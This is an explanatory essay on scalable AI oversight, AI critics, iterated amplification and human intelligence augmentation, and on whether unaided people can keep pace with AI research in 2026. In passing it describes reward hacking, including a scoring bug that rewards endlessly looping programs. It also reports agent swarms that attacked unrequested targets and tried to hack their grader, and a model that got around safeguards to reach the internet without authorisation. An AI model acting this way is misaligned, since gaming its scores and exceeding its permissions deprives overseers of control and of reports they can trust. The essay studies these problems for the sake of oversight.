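# AI-assisted oversight and human intelligence augmentation as ways to keep pace with AI progress

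## What AI-assisted oversight and intelligence augmentation are

AI-assisted oversight means using AI to help people evaluate the work of AI systems. Intelligence augmentation means raising people's own problem-solving ability by genetic, neural or other biological means. Researchers have proposed both because AI systems produce more work, and harder work, than the people responsible for it can check unaided. Technical papers often use the terms "scalable" or "amplified" oversight for the first approach. Writers in the 1950s and 1960s used "amplifying" or "augmenting" intelligence to mean giving people computers, which today count as tools rather than intelligence augmentation.

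### An overnight change to a training system

Suppose a group of AI agents at an AI company writes a change to the company's training system overnight, and a researcher has to decide in the morning whether to approve it. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to work towards a goal in steps, reading files, running code and choosing what to do next without a person directing each step. Agents can also divide work among themselves. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a lead agent that hands parts of a job to other agents, which research, debug and build in parallel. The change the researcher has to review is several thousand lines long and passes every automatic test, but it also alters the code that scores a model's answers during training. Reading it properly would take her most of a week, and the next training run starts this afternoon.

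The company is invented, but real companies face the same bottleneck. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, explains that code review used to work because senior engineers happened to read code faster than juniors could write it. Agents now write a thousand lines in moments, and people read no faster than before. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the bottleneck figure may be somewhat inflated.

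The researcher's company has roughly four ways to respond.

It could give her a second AI model to help her check. The model might summarise the change, point to the lines that affect scoring, and write a test that would fail if those lines were wrong, but she would still decide. Osmani works this way on his own projects, where agents sort the queue of incoming changes for him.

It could let an AI do the checking and ask her only to sign off, or not involve her at all. In the survey that Kerner reports, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Even careful engineers are moving in this direction. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdraws his earlier advice to review every generated line and accepts that agents can do some reviews, provided a person is still responsible for the decision to ship.

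Human intelligence augmentation could make reviewers more able, so that a change that now takes them a week to understand would take an hour. Nobody can do this within a day, so it makes sense only as a longer-term plan.

Or it could slow the work to her speed by postponing the run until someone has read the change, or by capping how much the agents may submit. Capability restraint applies the same approach to the whole field by deliberately slowing or stopping the development of more powerful AI.

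A company or a government can combine these approaches, and slowing down gives the others more time to work. But they rest on different assumptions about what the researcher lacks. Knowing how human judgements get into a model helps explain why her approval matters so much.

### How errors of judgement become errors in a model

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. This gives the model many skills but no particular tendency to use them as its developers would like. Developers therefore train it further on human judgements. People rate the model's answers or pick the better of two. Since people cannot rate millions of answers, the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements. They then adjust the main model, over many rounds, towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Adjusting a system towards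 whatever earns a higher score is called reinforcement learning.

A judge's score for an answer is S = V + E, where V is the answer's real value and E is the judge's error. Training pushes S upwards. Careless errors differ from judge to judge and mostly cancel over thousands of ratings, but errors that judges share, such as overrating confident prose or missing the same kind of bug, do not cancel, and the reward model learns them. The main model can then earn a higher score by raising E without improving V, and training will tend to produce this behavior where it is easier than improving V.

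*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an office-cleaning robot. Its designers want it to maximise something like how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the designers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on visible dirt can score well by covering up messes. The researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In the overnight change, a flaw in the scoring code would be like an error shared by every judge, and if she approved the change, the flaw would affect every model the company trains with that code.

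A model is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) offers a practical way to distinguish misalignment from incompetence. It counts a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a short round of extra training, gets the model to perform well. The paper calls a model misaligned if the model is capable of a task but still performs badly when simply asked to do it. This broad definition covers both a model that learned the right answer in training but doesn't give it and one that acts to mislead its supervisors. Any scheme in which one AI helps to check another has to allow for both, since the helper may be misaligned too.

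The overnight change also matters because it is a step in building the next model. If agents write training code faster than people did, the next model arrives sooner, and it may write training code faster still. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who described the extreme case in 1965. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The reviewer can fall behind even if the loop never reaches that extreme, because each round gives her more to read while her own ability stays the same.

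### From intelligence amplifiers to scalable oversight

People hoped to close such a gap with machines before the gap existed. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer Ashby (1956) wrote that people had built "a civilization beyond our understanding" and asked where the intelligence to run it might come from. He thought looking for abler people could yield little, because tests found hardly anyone with an IQ over 150 and nobody over 200. He suggested by analogy that the Romans might have considered breeding stronger slaves, but the real gain in physical power came from the steam engine.

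The absence of IQ scores of 200 is weak evidence about how able a person could become, because test designers set the scale by how people rank against one another. On the modern scale, only about one person in 75 billion would score 200.

Ashby's positive proposal has lasted better. He argued that solving a problem means selecting an answer from all the possible ones, and that a small selection can set off a large one. Choosing between two plumbers is a one-bit choice, but his secretary then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. In the same way, a person could name the conditions that a good solution must meet and leave a machine to search for something that meets them. His example was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten crimes of violence a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. He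 answered at length the objection that the search would take too long, but specifying the right conditions now looks harder. A society could meet all three of his and still be miserable, just as a robot could meet the condition of leaving no visible dirt while the office stayed filthy.

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, gave people a larger role. A psychologist, he recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching, calculating, plotting graphs. He proposed that computers take over this clerical work while people set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results. In Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, people likewise set the strategy and the company's AI model, Claude, executes the work. But in Licklider's work, producing a graph took hours and judging it took seconds. For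 the researcher with the overnight change, the reverse is true. Licklider also conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking eventually, and guessed that the partnership might last 15 years, or 10, or 500 before then.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart took the partnership further by proposing to improve a whole system: a person together with the artefacts, language and methods that the person has trained to use. He accepted Ashby's phrase "intelligence amplification" but said he was not trying to raise native intelligence, and he doubted that native intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness. If he was right, better tools can still help a lot before anyone needs to alter the brain. He also recommended pursuing the quickest gains first, starting with help for computer programmers, and using the added effectiveness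 to pursue the next gains. This is the same kind of loop as AI speeding up AI research, except that it includes a person.

Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, contrasted artificial intelligence with Intelligence Amplification as routes to superhuman ability. He took amplification to include networks, better interfaces and direct links between brain and computer. He thought it looked much easier, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He had hoped it would also be safer, but by the end of the essay he was no longer sure. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and a mind with humanity's evolutionary history of deadly competition might be less benign than one built from scratch. He also thought that laws against building superhuman machines would only ensure that somebody else built them first, and that confinement would fail if a machine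 thought a million times faster than its guards.

Amodei and colleagues turned this worry into an engineering problem. They listed scalable oversight among five practical problems in AI safety. In their version, a person can judge the robot's work well by looking closely, but has time to do so only occasionally. They mainly suggested letting the system see its true reward on a small fraction of attempts and learn which more readily available signals predict it, and under what conditions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats this problem as a narrower version of the overall alignment problem.

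Bowman and colleagues focus on limited ability instead of limited time. They define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. This difference affects which responses would work. If the researcher lacks only time, postponing the run would solve her problem, and hiring might too. If the change rests on ideas she could not understand in a month, more hours will not help, and she needs either an assistant that can make the question manageable for her or more ability of her own. She may not know which problem she has.

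### More people, abler people and better tools

Hiring more reviewers is different from having more capable ones, because only some problems can be divided. By Ashby's arithmetic, a problem with a thousand components and a hundred options for each has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ possible solutions, but only 100,000 options need checking if each component can be settled separately. Ten reviewers can likewise split a large change between them if its parts are independent, but if the fault lies in how two distant parts interact, one person has to keep both in mind at once.

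An experiment by Bowman and colleagues allows a comparison of several of these remedies. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions, which were either exam questions on specialised subjects or questions about a story of about 5,000 words with five minutes to answer. They first worked with a chat assistant that often made mistakes, then worked on new questions without it. The results for each task come from four people.

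| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Timed reading questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided (average) | 57% | 49% |
| Four people, unaided, answers pooled | 66% | 50% |
| The AI model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the AI model (average) | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the AI model, answers pooled | 78% | 86% |
| The excluded participant, unaided | 84% | 89% |

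Pooling the answers of four unaided people added nine points on the exam questions but only about one on the reading, probably because different people know different facts, while nobody had time to read the story. The AI model helped on both tasks. The last row shows two people, one in each group, whom the researchers left out because the study needed participants who lacked something the model could supply. One was apparently very good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, though the researchers could not fully rule out cheating. Without any help, they scored higher than the assisted groups. Two people are too few to prove much, and the assistant of 2022 was far weaker than current ones. Still, the gap between an average person and an exceptional one was larger here than the gain from the tool, and gaps like this make augmentation tempting.

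External tools and changes to the brain also differ in ways that test scores don't measure. Older discussions often grouped the two together. The reading list *Intelligence augmentation*, for example, puts machines, drugs and "developmental or genetic tampering" under one heading. A company can give a software tool to every reviewer overnight and withdraw it the next day if it is faulty. But the tool may come from the same developer as the system it checks and miss the same bugs. A reviewer whose own ability has improved does not depend on the AI in that way, but biological change is slow, carries medical risk, and cannot be reversed with a software update.

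The hardest distinction to maintain in practice is between helping a judge and replacing one. Licklider already knew of systems whose operators did only what the designers had failed to automate, and he suggested calling them "humanly extended machines". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce an AI system's risks, in which people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. An assistant can weaken that understanding without anyone noticing. In the 2022 experiment, participants sometimes accepted false claims because the assistant made them sound plausible, and groups' pooled answers to exam questions were right 81% of the time when they carried the maximum confidence of 99%.

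If the researcher would have had no way to find out that her assistant had wrongly reported the scoring code was fine, then the AI has done the checking. This is true even if she pressed the button herself, and whatever the company's procedures call it. Gaube and colleagues describe such arrangements as an illusion of control, because the person is responsible but lacks the means to prevent harm.

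## The argument that unaided humans cannot keep pace

A company could avoid the illusion of control by having people check all AI work themselves. The case for AI-assisted oversight and for intelligence augmentation begins with the claim that people can no longer do this. It has four premises:

1. AI output is growing faster, in volume and in difficulty, than people's capacity to check it.
2. Safety depends on people judging that output soundly.
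3. Developers and governments will not slow AI development enough to close the gap.
4. If nobody slows it, only AI help or much more able people can close the gap.

If all four are true, safe AI development needs AI help, much more able people, or both.

The conclusion is that the remedies are necessary, which does not mean they will work. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports a fear among AI companies that humanity will get "left in the dust", in the words of Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, unless they hand safety work to AI. The article says this may be the only solution available, but that this does not make it a good one. Somebody could accept all four premises and still expect both AI help and augmentation to fail. For that person, the argument is mainly a reason to get developers to slow down, which would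 make premise 3 false.

### How fast AI output is growing

AI companies have begun to publish how much of their own work AI does, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects the figures. Google said that AI generates 75% of its new code, OpenAI said 80% of its own, and Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. Anthropic also reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this supervising and approving without understanding what the model produced.

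These figures are shares, while premise 1 is about growth. If engineers still write as much by hand as they used to, an AI share of 80% means total output has grown fivefold, since 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If they now ask a model for what they used to write by hand, total output may not have grown at all. Bodkin and colleagues also measured volume directly, in public code repositories from more than 200 organisations that work on AI. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024, while human review comments per line fell by about half.

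Producing more code does not necessarily produce more research. In 2025 a writer on Redwood Research's blog guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very little value. Another reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If coding takes up a fraction f of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. If coding takes half the time, even making it instant would only double the project's speed. Thomas Kwa of METR, a group that evaluates AI models and their developers, similarly argues that work other than coding limits how much Anthropic's researchers have gained from AI, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

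Checking is part of that other work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This complicates premise 1, because a company that insists on people reviewing everything cannot release work faster than they review it. Output outpaces review only when the company lets work through unread, and the faster coding gets, the more work is held up by waiting for review. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who wrote that people there were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago, and now have to ask another copy of the model to read it.

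Evidence about how hard it is to keep pace comes mostly from measures of what models can do. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying its progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on a combined index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

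Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which are also the tasks where people need the least help checking.

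The speedup has a plausible explanation other than the 80% figure. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. The usual explanation for that jump is large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. Anthropic's jump in late 2025 could have come from the same change, made later. If so, the two companies have each sped up once, and there is less reason to expect the pace to double again. But premise 1 doesn't depend on the cause, because reviewers at Anthropic face more capable models sooner either way.

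Pretraining loss provides a second set of measurements. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard way of expressing the loss, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

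That break is striking, but the evidence for it comes from less than a year of recent models from one company. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March, and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the steep stretch reflects the company catching up, and the trend should flatten out.

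Neither the index nor the loss measures how much harder a model's work has become to check. A model that predicts code better may write code that is easier to follow. The measurements are evidence that models' ability has been rising faster than it did before 2026, and there is no sign of a matching rise in reviewers' ability. Measuring a model's abilities is one form of checking, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this has become harder.

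### Volume and difficulty

Volume and difficulty limit reviewers in different ways, as a small calculation with invented figures can show. If ten engineers each spend two hours a day carefully reading code at 400 lines an hour, together they can read 8,000 lines a day.

| Situation | Lines submitted a day | Lines the team can read | Share the team can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, 100 lines each | 1,000 | 8,000 | All |
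| Agents, 3,000 lines each | 30,000 | 8,000 | 27% |
| Output doubles twice more | 120,000 | 8,000 | 7% |
| Same output, four times slower to follow | 120,000 | 2,000 | Under 2% |

In the third row, the company could still keep up by hiring people who only review. A full-time reviewer who reads six hours a day covers 2,400 lines, so 50 of them could read everything. Hiring more engineers with agents wouldn't help, because each would add more lines than he or she could review.

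The team could also read selectively. Suppose 5% of the lines, or 6,000 a day, affect training or security. Ten engineers can read all of them if the code is of ordinary difficulty, but only a third if it takes four times as long to follow. Someone also has to identify the 5% correctly without reading the rest, a job engineers already give to AI.

At some level of difficulty, extra reading time stops helping. But Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes things that experts cannot understand. If they are right, the present problem is mostly a shortage of attention, and fairly simple tools might help a lot.

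### What people have to judge

Premise 2, that safety depends on people judging AI output soundly, is false if it means that people must judge every output. A company can run unread code in a sealed environment and test a program's behaviour without following each line. Somebody must still judge whether the environment contains the code and whether the tests measure the right thing.

Recent failures involved those same safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2016 paper with the cleaning robot, describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. He writes that a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. A flaw that has passed from training code into a model is also expensive to fix. Bodkin and colleagues note that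 removing it requires training the model again, and that nobody may detect it in the first place.

So people need to judge the whole arrangement well enough to decide whether to proceed, which is easier than reading everything but still hard. Anthropic's case in early 2026 that automated research posed little risk relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and earlier research showing that such answers are badly calibrated. Later, with much deeper access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It could not settle whether those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but thought it plausible that they had.

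### Carlsmith's case for using AI labour

The most careful defence of relying on AI help comes from Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic. He pictures each developer as having a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, meaning the most powerful AI it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three factors determine whether a civilisation manages this:

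- Safety progress widens the range, for example through better control of an AI's motives or tighter limits on what it can do.
- Risk evaluation tracks where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and forecasts where the next step will land.
- Capability restraint holds development back when the next step would leave the range.

He compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces have toxic slime on them. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak torch, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

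Carlsmith's essay "AI for AI safety" adds two feedback loops. In one, AI labour makes AI more capable, which yields better AI labour. In the other, developers use safe AI labour to strengthen safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint, which gives them safe access to more capable AI labour. If the first loop runs on AI while safety work still depends on people, the frontier soon leaves the safe range unless somebody exercises a great deal of sustained restraint. Carlsmith therefore wants AI labour to strengthen all three factors. It would advance safety by automating alignment research, and improve risk evaluation by monitoring other systems and making forecasts more accurate. It would support restraint by helping to build chips that report how people use them and inspection methods that rivals could trust.

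The plan needs what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", a stage at which AI is able enough to help greatly but, given people's precautions, unable to disempower humanity. He says the plan could fail if there is no such stage, if developers pass through it too quickly to use it, or if they can't get useful work out of the models while it lasts. If developers can exercise only a limited amount of restraint, the sweet spot seems the best time to use it. Carlsmith concedes that restraint may instead improve with practice, and that people have good reason to doubt anyone who races toward danger and promises to stop at the last second.

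He argues that long global pauses will be hard to achieve, so plans that rely only on restraint, or only on human labour, carry a heavy burden of proof. He doesn't claim that restraint is impossible, and he calls it extremely important even if AI can do alignment research. His argument supports using AI help, but it gives much weaker support to the stronger claim in premise 3, that nobody will slow development enough, because whether people do something depends on more than how hard it is.

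### Whether anyone will slow down

AI companies did slow down at times in 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports two delays. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until at least January and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

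Amodei's September essay called for slowing progress in three steps: giving outside evaluators employee-like access, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the time. He compared studying alignment in the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Carlsmith makes a similar point about where restraint is most useful.

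Other proposals set out what would trigger a slowdown. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. This would tie the pace of development to people's ability to check it. Bodkin and colleagues also describe a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to cap the computing power used in capabilities research.

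| Measure | Who | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in training the most powerful models | OpenAI | Took place in September |
| Delay in pretraining the next model | Anthropic | Runs until January at least |
| 14-day wait before a new frontier model works on improving later ones | Anthropic | Company experiment |
| 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind | Amodei | Proposal for legislation |
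| Limits tied to loss and to monitoring ability | Pachocki | Proposal for companies |
| Computing caps, and a wait before models do AI research | Lifland and colleagues | Proposal for US regulation |

The waiting periods in the table come from Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). The 14 days could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

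To illustrate how much such waits could slow progress, suppose that a company trains a new frontier model every 90 days and that each model must help build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and slow progress by about 13%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 40% to 50%, roughly enough to cancel the doubling that METR estimated. These estimates are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

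Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for argument's sake, that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of ability, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, even though the driver needs to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 km/h would be a fairer comparison.

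A limit on pretraining also leaves companies other ways to make models more capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or spend the time finding better ways to train.

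In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has also argued that one company pausing alone would only change who leads. It wants a mechanism that lets several companies in several countries verify that the others have slowed down too.

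Those are serious obstacles, but the people describing them also help decide how fast AI develops. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving that decision to a chief executive whose company is winning the race. METR measured Anthropic's doubled pace in the same autumn that Amodei was calling for a slowdown, a contrast ABC News drew at the time in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a commentary on METR's findings, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the labs could choose to stop, or others could stop them.

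Premise 3 fits 2026, when delays lasted weeks while the pace of progress roughly doubled, but it is weaker as a forecast. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, two of Amodei's main competitors, responded favourably to his proposal, and within three months his company was delaying a model without an emergency forcing it to. Believing premise 3 can also make it true, because a company that thinks restraint is hopeless has less reason to try it. A stronger opposing view holds that developers must halt AI to allow time to augment people. This view rejects premise 3 but accepts the conclusion that abler people are needed.

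### Other ways to close the gap

Premise 4 leaves out at least four other remedies: larger staffs, better institutions, formal guarantees and simpler systems.

The most obvious response is to hire more people. According to Transformer's article, the number of full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risk grew from about 100 in 2018, when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, to about 600 by 2025, or about 29% a year. The amount of code that the median contributor submitted in Bodkin and colleagues' repositories grew by about 59% a year. These figures describe different groups, so the comparison is rough, but hiring would have to speed up considerably just to keep up with the volume of code. It would help least with faults that one person has to understand as a whole. Still, a field of 600 people is tiny relative to what AI companies spend, and nobody has shown that it could not be ten times larger.

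Better institutions can make the same number of people more effective. Amodei's embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, would put skilled reviewers where the important decisions happen. Comprehension audits, in which outsiders test whether staff understand their own projects, would help a company notice when that understanding has slipped. METR did about 28 person-weeks of work over eleven weeks at Anthropic and produced more public information about the company's pace than Anthropic's own announcements had. But evaluators depend on what a company lets them see and publish, and laws take time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Institutions are most valuable when they can make a company wait, which is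 a form of restraint.

Formal guarantees would replace some judgement with proof. Carlsmith counts being able to formally verify AI systems' safety properties among the milestones worth aiming for. If a small, trusted program can check a proof that code never leaks a password, a reviewer has to read only the statement that was proved, however long the code is. That would help reviewers keep up with the volume of code. But the statement may not cover everything that matters, which was the weakness in Ashby's plan for a society with few crimes and low unemployment. Nobody knows how to state "pursues what its users intend" in a form that a program could prove. Carlsmith also warns that developers who insist on provable safety may neglect less rigorous measures that would help more. If AI writes the proofs, reviewers still rely partly on AI help, but this help is unusually safe because they don't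 have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

Developers could instead build systems that people find easier to understand, or limit AI to tools that answer questions and take no actions of their own. Carlsmith mentions a worldwide ban on autonomous general agents as one version of the second approach. Simpler systems would be easier to check, and tools that don't act would produce less to check. But a company that gives up agents while its rivals keep them will probably lose ground, so these approaches need either the loss in performance to be small or companies to agree to accept it together.

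Larger staffs and formal proofs weaken premise 4 most, because a single company can adopt them without waiting for its rivals. They work best for handling a large volume of work and for checking properties that can be stated exactly.

### Which versions of the argument survive

A few companies and governments set the pace of AI development and could slow it, so it is wrong to claim that humanity has no option except AI help or augmentation. But if AI output keeps growing as it did in 2026, developers will still have to slow down, give reviewers AI help, or find reviewers who are much more able. They can combine these options, and more staff and more proofs would reduce how much of each they need.

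Human intelligence augmentation is too slow to help before the next model arrives, so in practice it depends on a long period of restraint in AI development. A company that intends to keep its present pace can either use AI to help review work or let work through unread.

The version of the argument about volume has the best evidence and requires the least of AI. A reviewer with too much to read can use a model to sort changes and write tests, then check samples of its work herself. The version about difficulty rests on benchmark scores and loss curves, which measure what models can do but give little evidence of what reviewers can follow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that an AI able to design its own successor doesn't exist yet and is not inevitable. But reviewers would need the most help with work too difficult for them to follow, and they could no longer check samples of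 that work themselves. Advocates of relying on AI for such work have to show that a person can use a model's help to judge an answer she could not have judged alone, and that she can tell when the model is misleading her.

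## How AI can help a person judge work beyond their own ability

People can often recognise a good answer they could not have found. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97, though finding those two factors takes much longer. All the methods of AI-assisted oversight rely on this kind of gap. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* states the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

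The paper acknowledges that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, because with only two possible answers, deciding whether "yes" is correct is as hard as answering the question. It argues that checking becomes easier again if the person also asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to come up with. The researcher with the overnight change has to decide whether it is safe to run, which is a yes-or-no question. If it isn't safe, the explanation is a particular bug, and she can test for it in minutes. But an explanation of why the change is safe would have to cover every line, because no single fact shows that a bug is absent.

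Other results are hard to check because they arrive too late. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of economic policy. A person might judge a policy from several years of growth figures, but a model would learn very slowly from such feedback.

AI mostly helps by searching for bugs, which lets a person test the claim that none exist. If the search finds nothing, that is some evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how capable the AI is and whether it would report a bug it found.

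Suppose the company trains its model partly on programming tasks, and the overnight change introduces a fault in the scoring code. The code runs each program the model writes against a set of tests, with a ten-second limit, and gives full marks if it records no failures. After the change, a test that runs out of time stops without recording a failure. A program that loops forever therefore gets full marks, and training would push the model towards writing such programs.

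### Critique

The simplest kind of help is a second model that looks for faults. Given the change, this critic reports that the scoring code returns an empty list of failures after a timeout. The researcher then writes a program that loops forever and runs it through the new code, and it gets full marks. She can reject the change without reading the rest. The company can also train the critic by rewarding it for faults she confirms.

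An AI critic can fail the person it is helping by inventing faults, which wastes their time, or by missing real ones. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and in code, though critics sometimes report problems that don't exist (recounted in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*). Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise and are better critics. Whether critique can keep pace with AI depends on which of these abilities grows faster.

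Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps, using a weaker AI model in place of the human judge. A stronger model solved competitive programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and the judge had to decide whether each solution was correct. In one condition the judge saw only the solver's defence of its answer, and in the other it also saw a critic's assessment. The researchers measured accuracy with a score that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight.

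The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, though one gain shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no detectable difference in the other two pairs. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two pairs where it made no detectable difference, the judge did much less of its own checking when a critic was involved and tended to summarise the critic's opinion. Neither condition held in those two pairs, so the study can't show which matters more.

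Where the critic helped, it mostly helped judges catch bad work. They approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, without rejecting many more of the right ones. The first critique produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. A company could therefore start with a single critique of each solution, provided that its reviewers run the looping program themselves instead of taking the critic's word for it.

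### Splitting the question into parts

Iterated amplification, a method proposed by Christiano and colleagues, has a person split a hard question into easier ones instead of relying on an AI critic to find the fault by itself. To check a code change, for example, a researcher asks which functions affect scoring, what each one returns for ordinary programs, and what each returns after an error. Copies of the current model answer these questions, and she combines their answers into a verdict on the change.

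The developers then train the model to predict the verdicts that she and the copies reach together. The improved model can answer alone questions that previously took the whole team, so she can give it harder sub-questions next time. Suppose she asks five sub-questions each time and training copies the team perfectly. The first model imitates her working alone. The second imitates her working with five helpers, which is equivalent to six short pieces of her work. The third is equivalent to 31 pieces and the fourth to 156.

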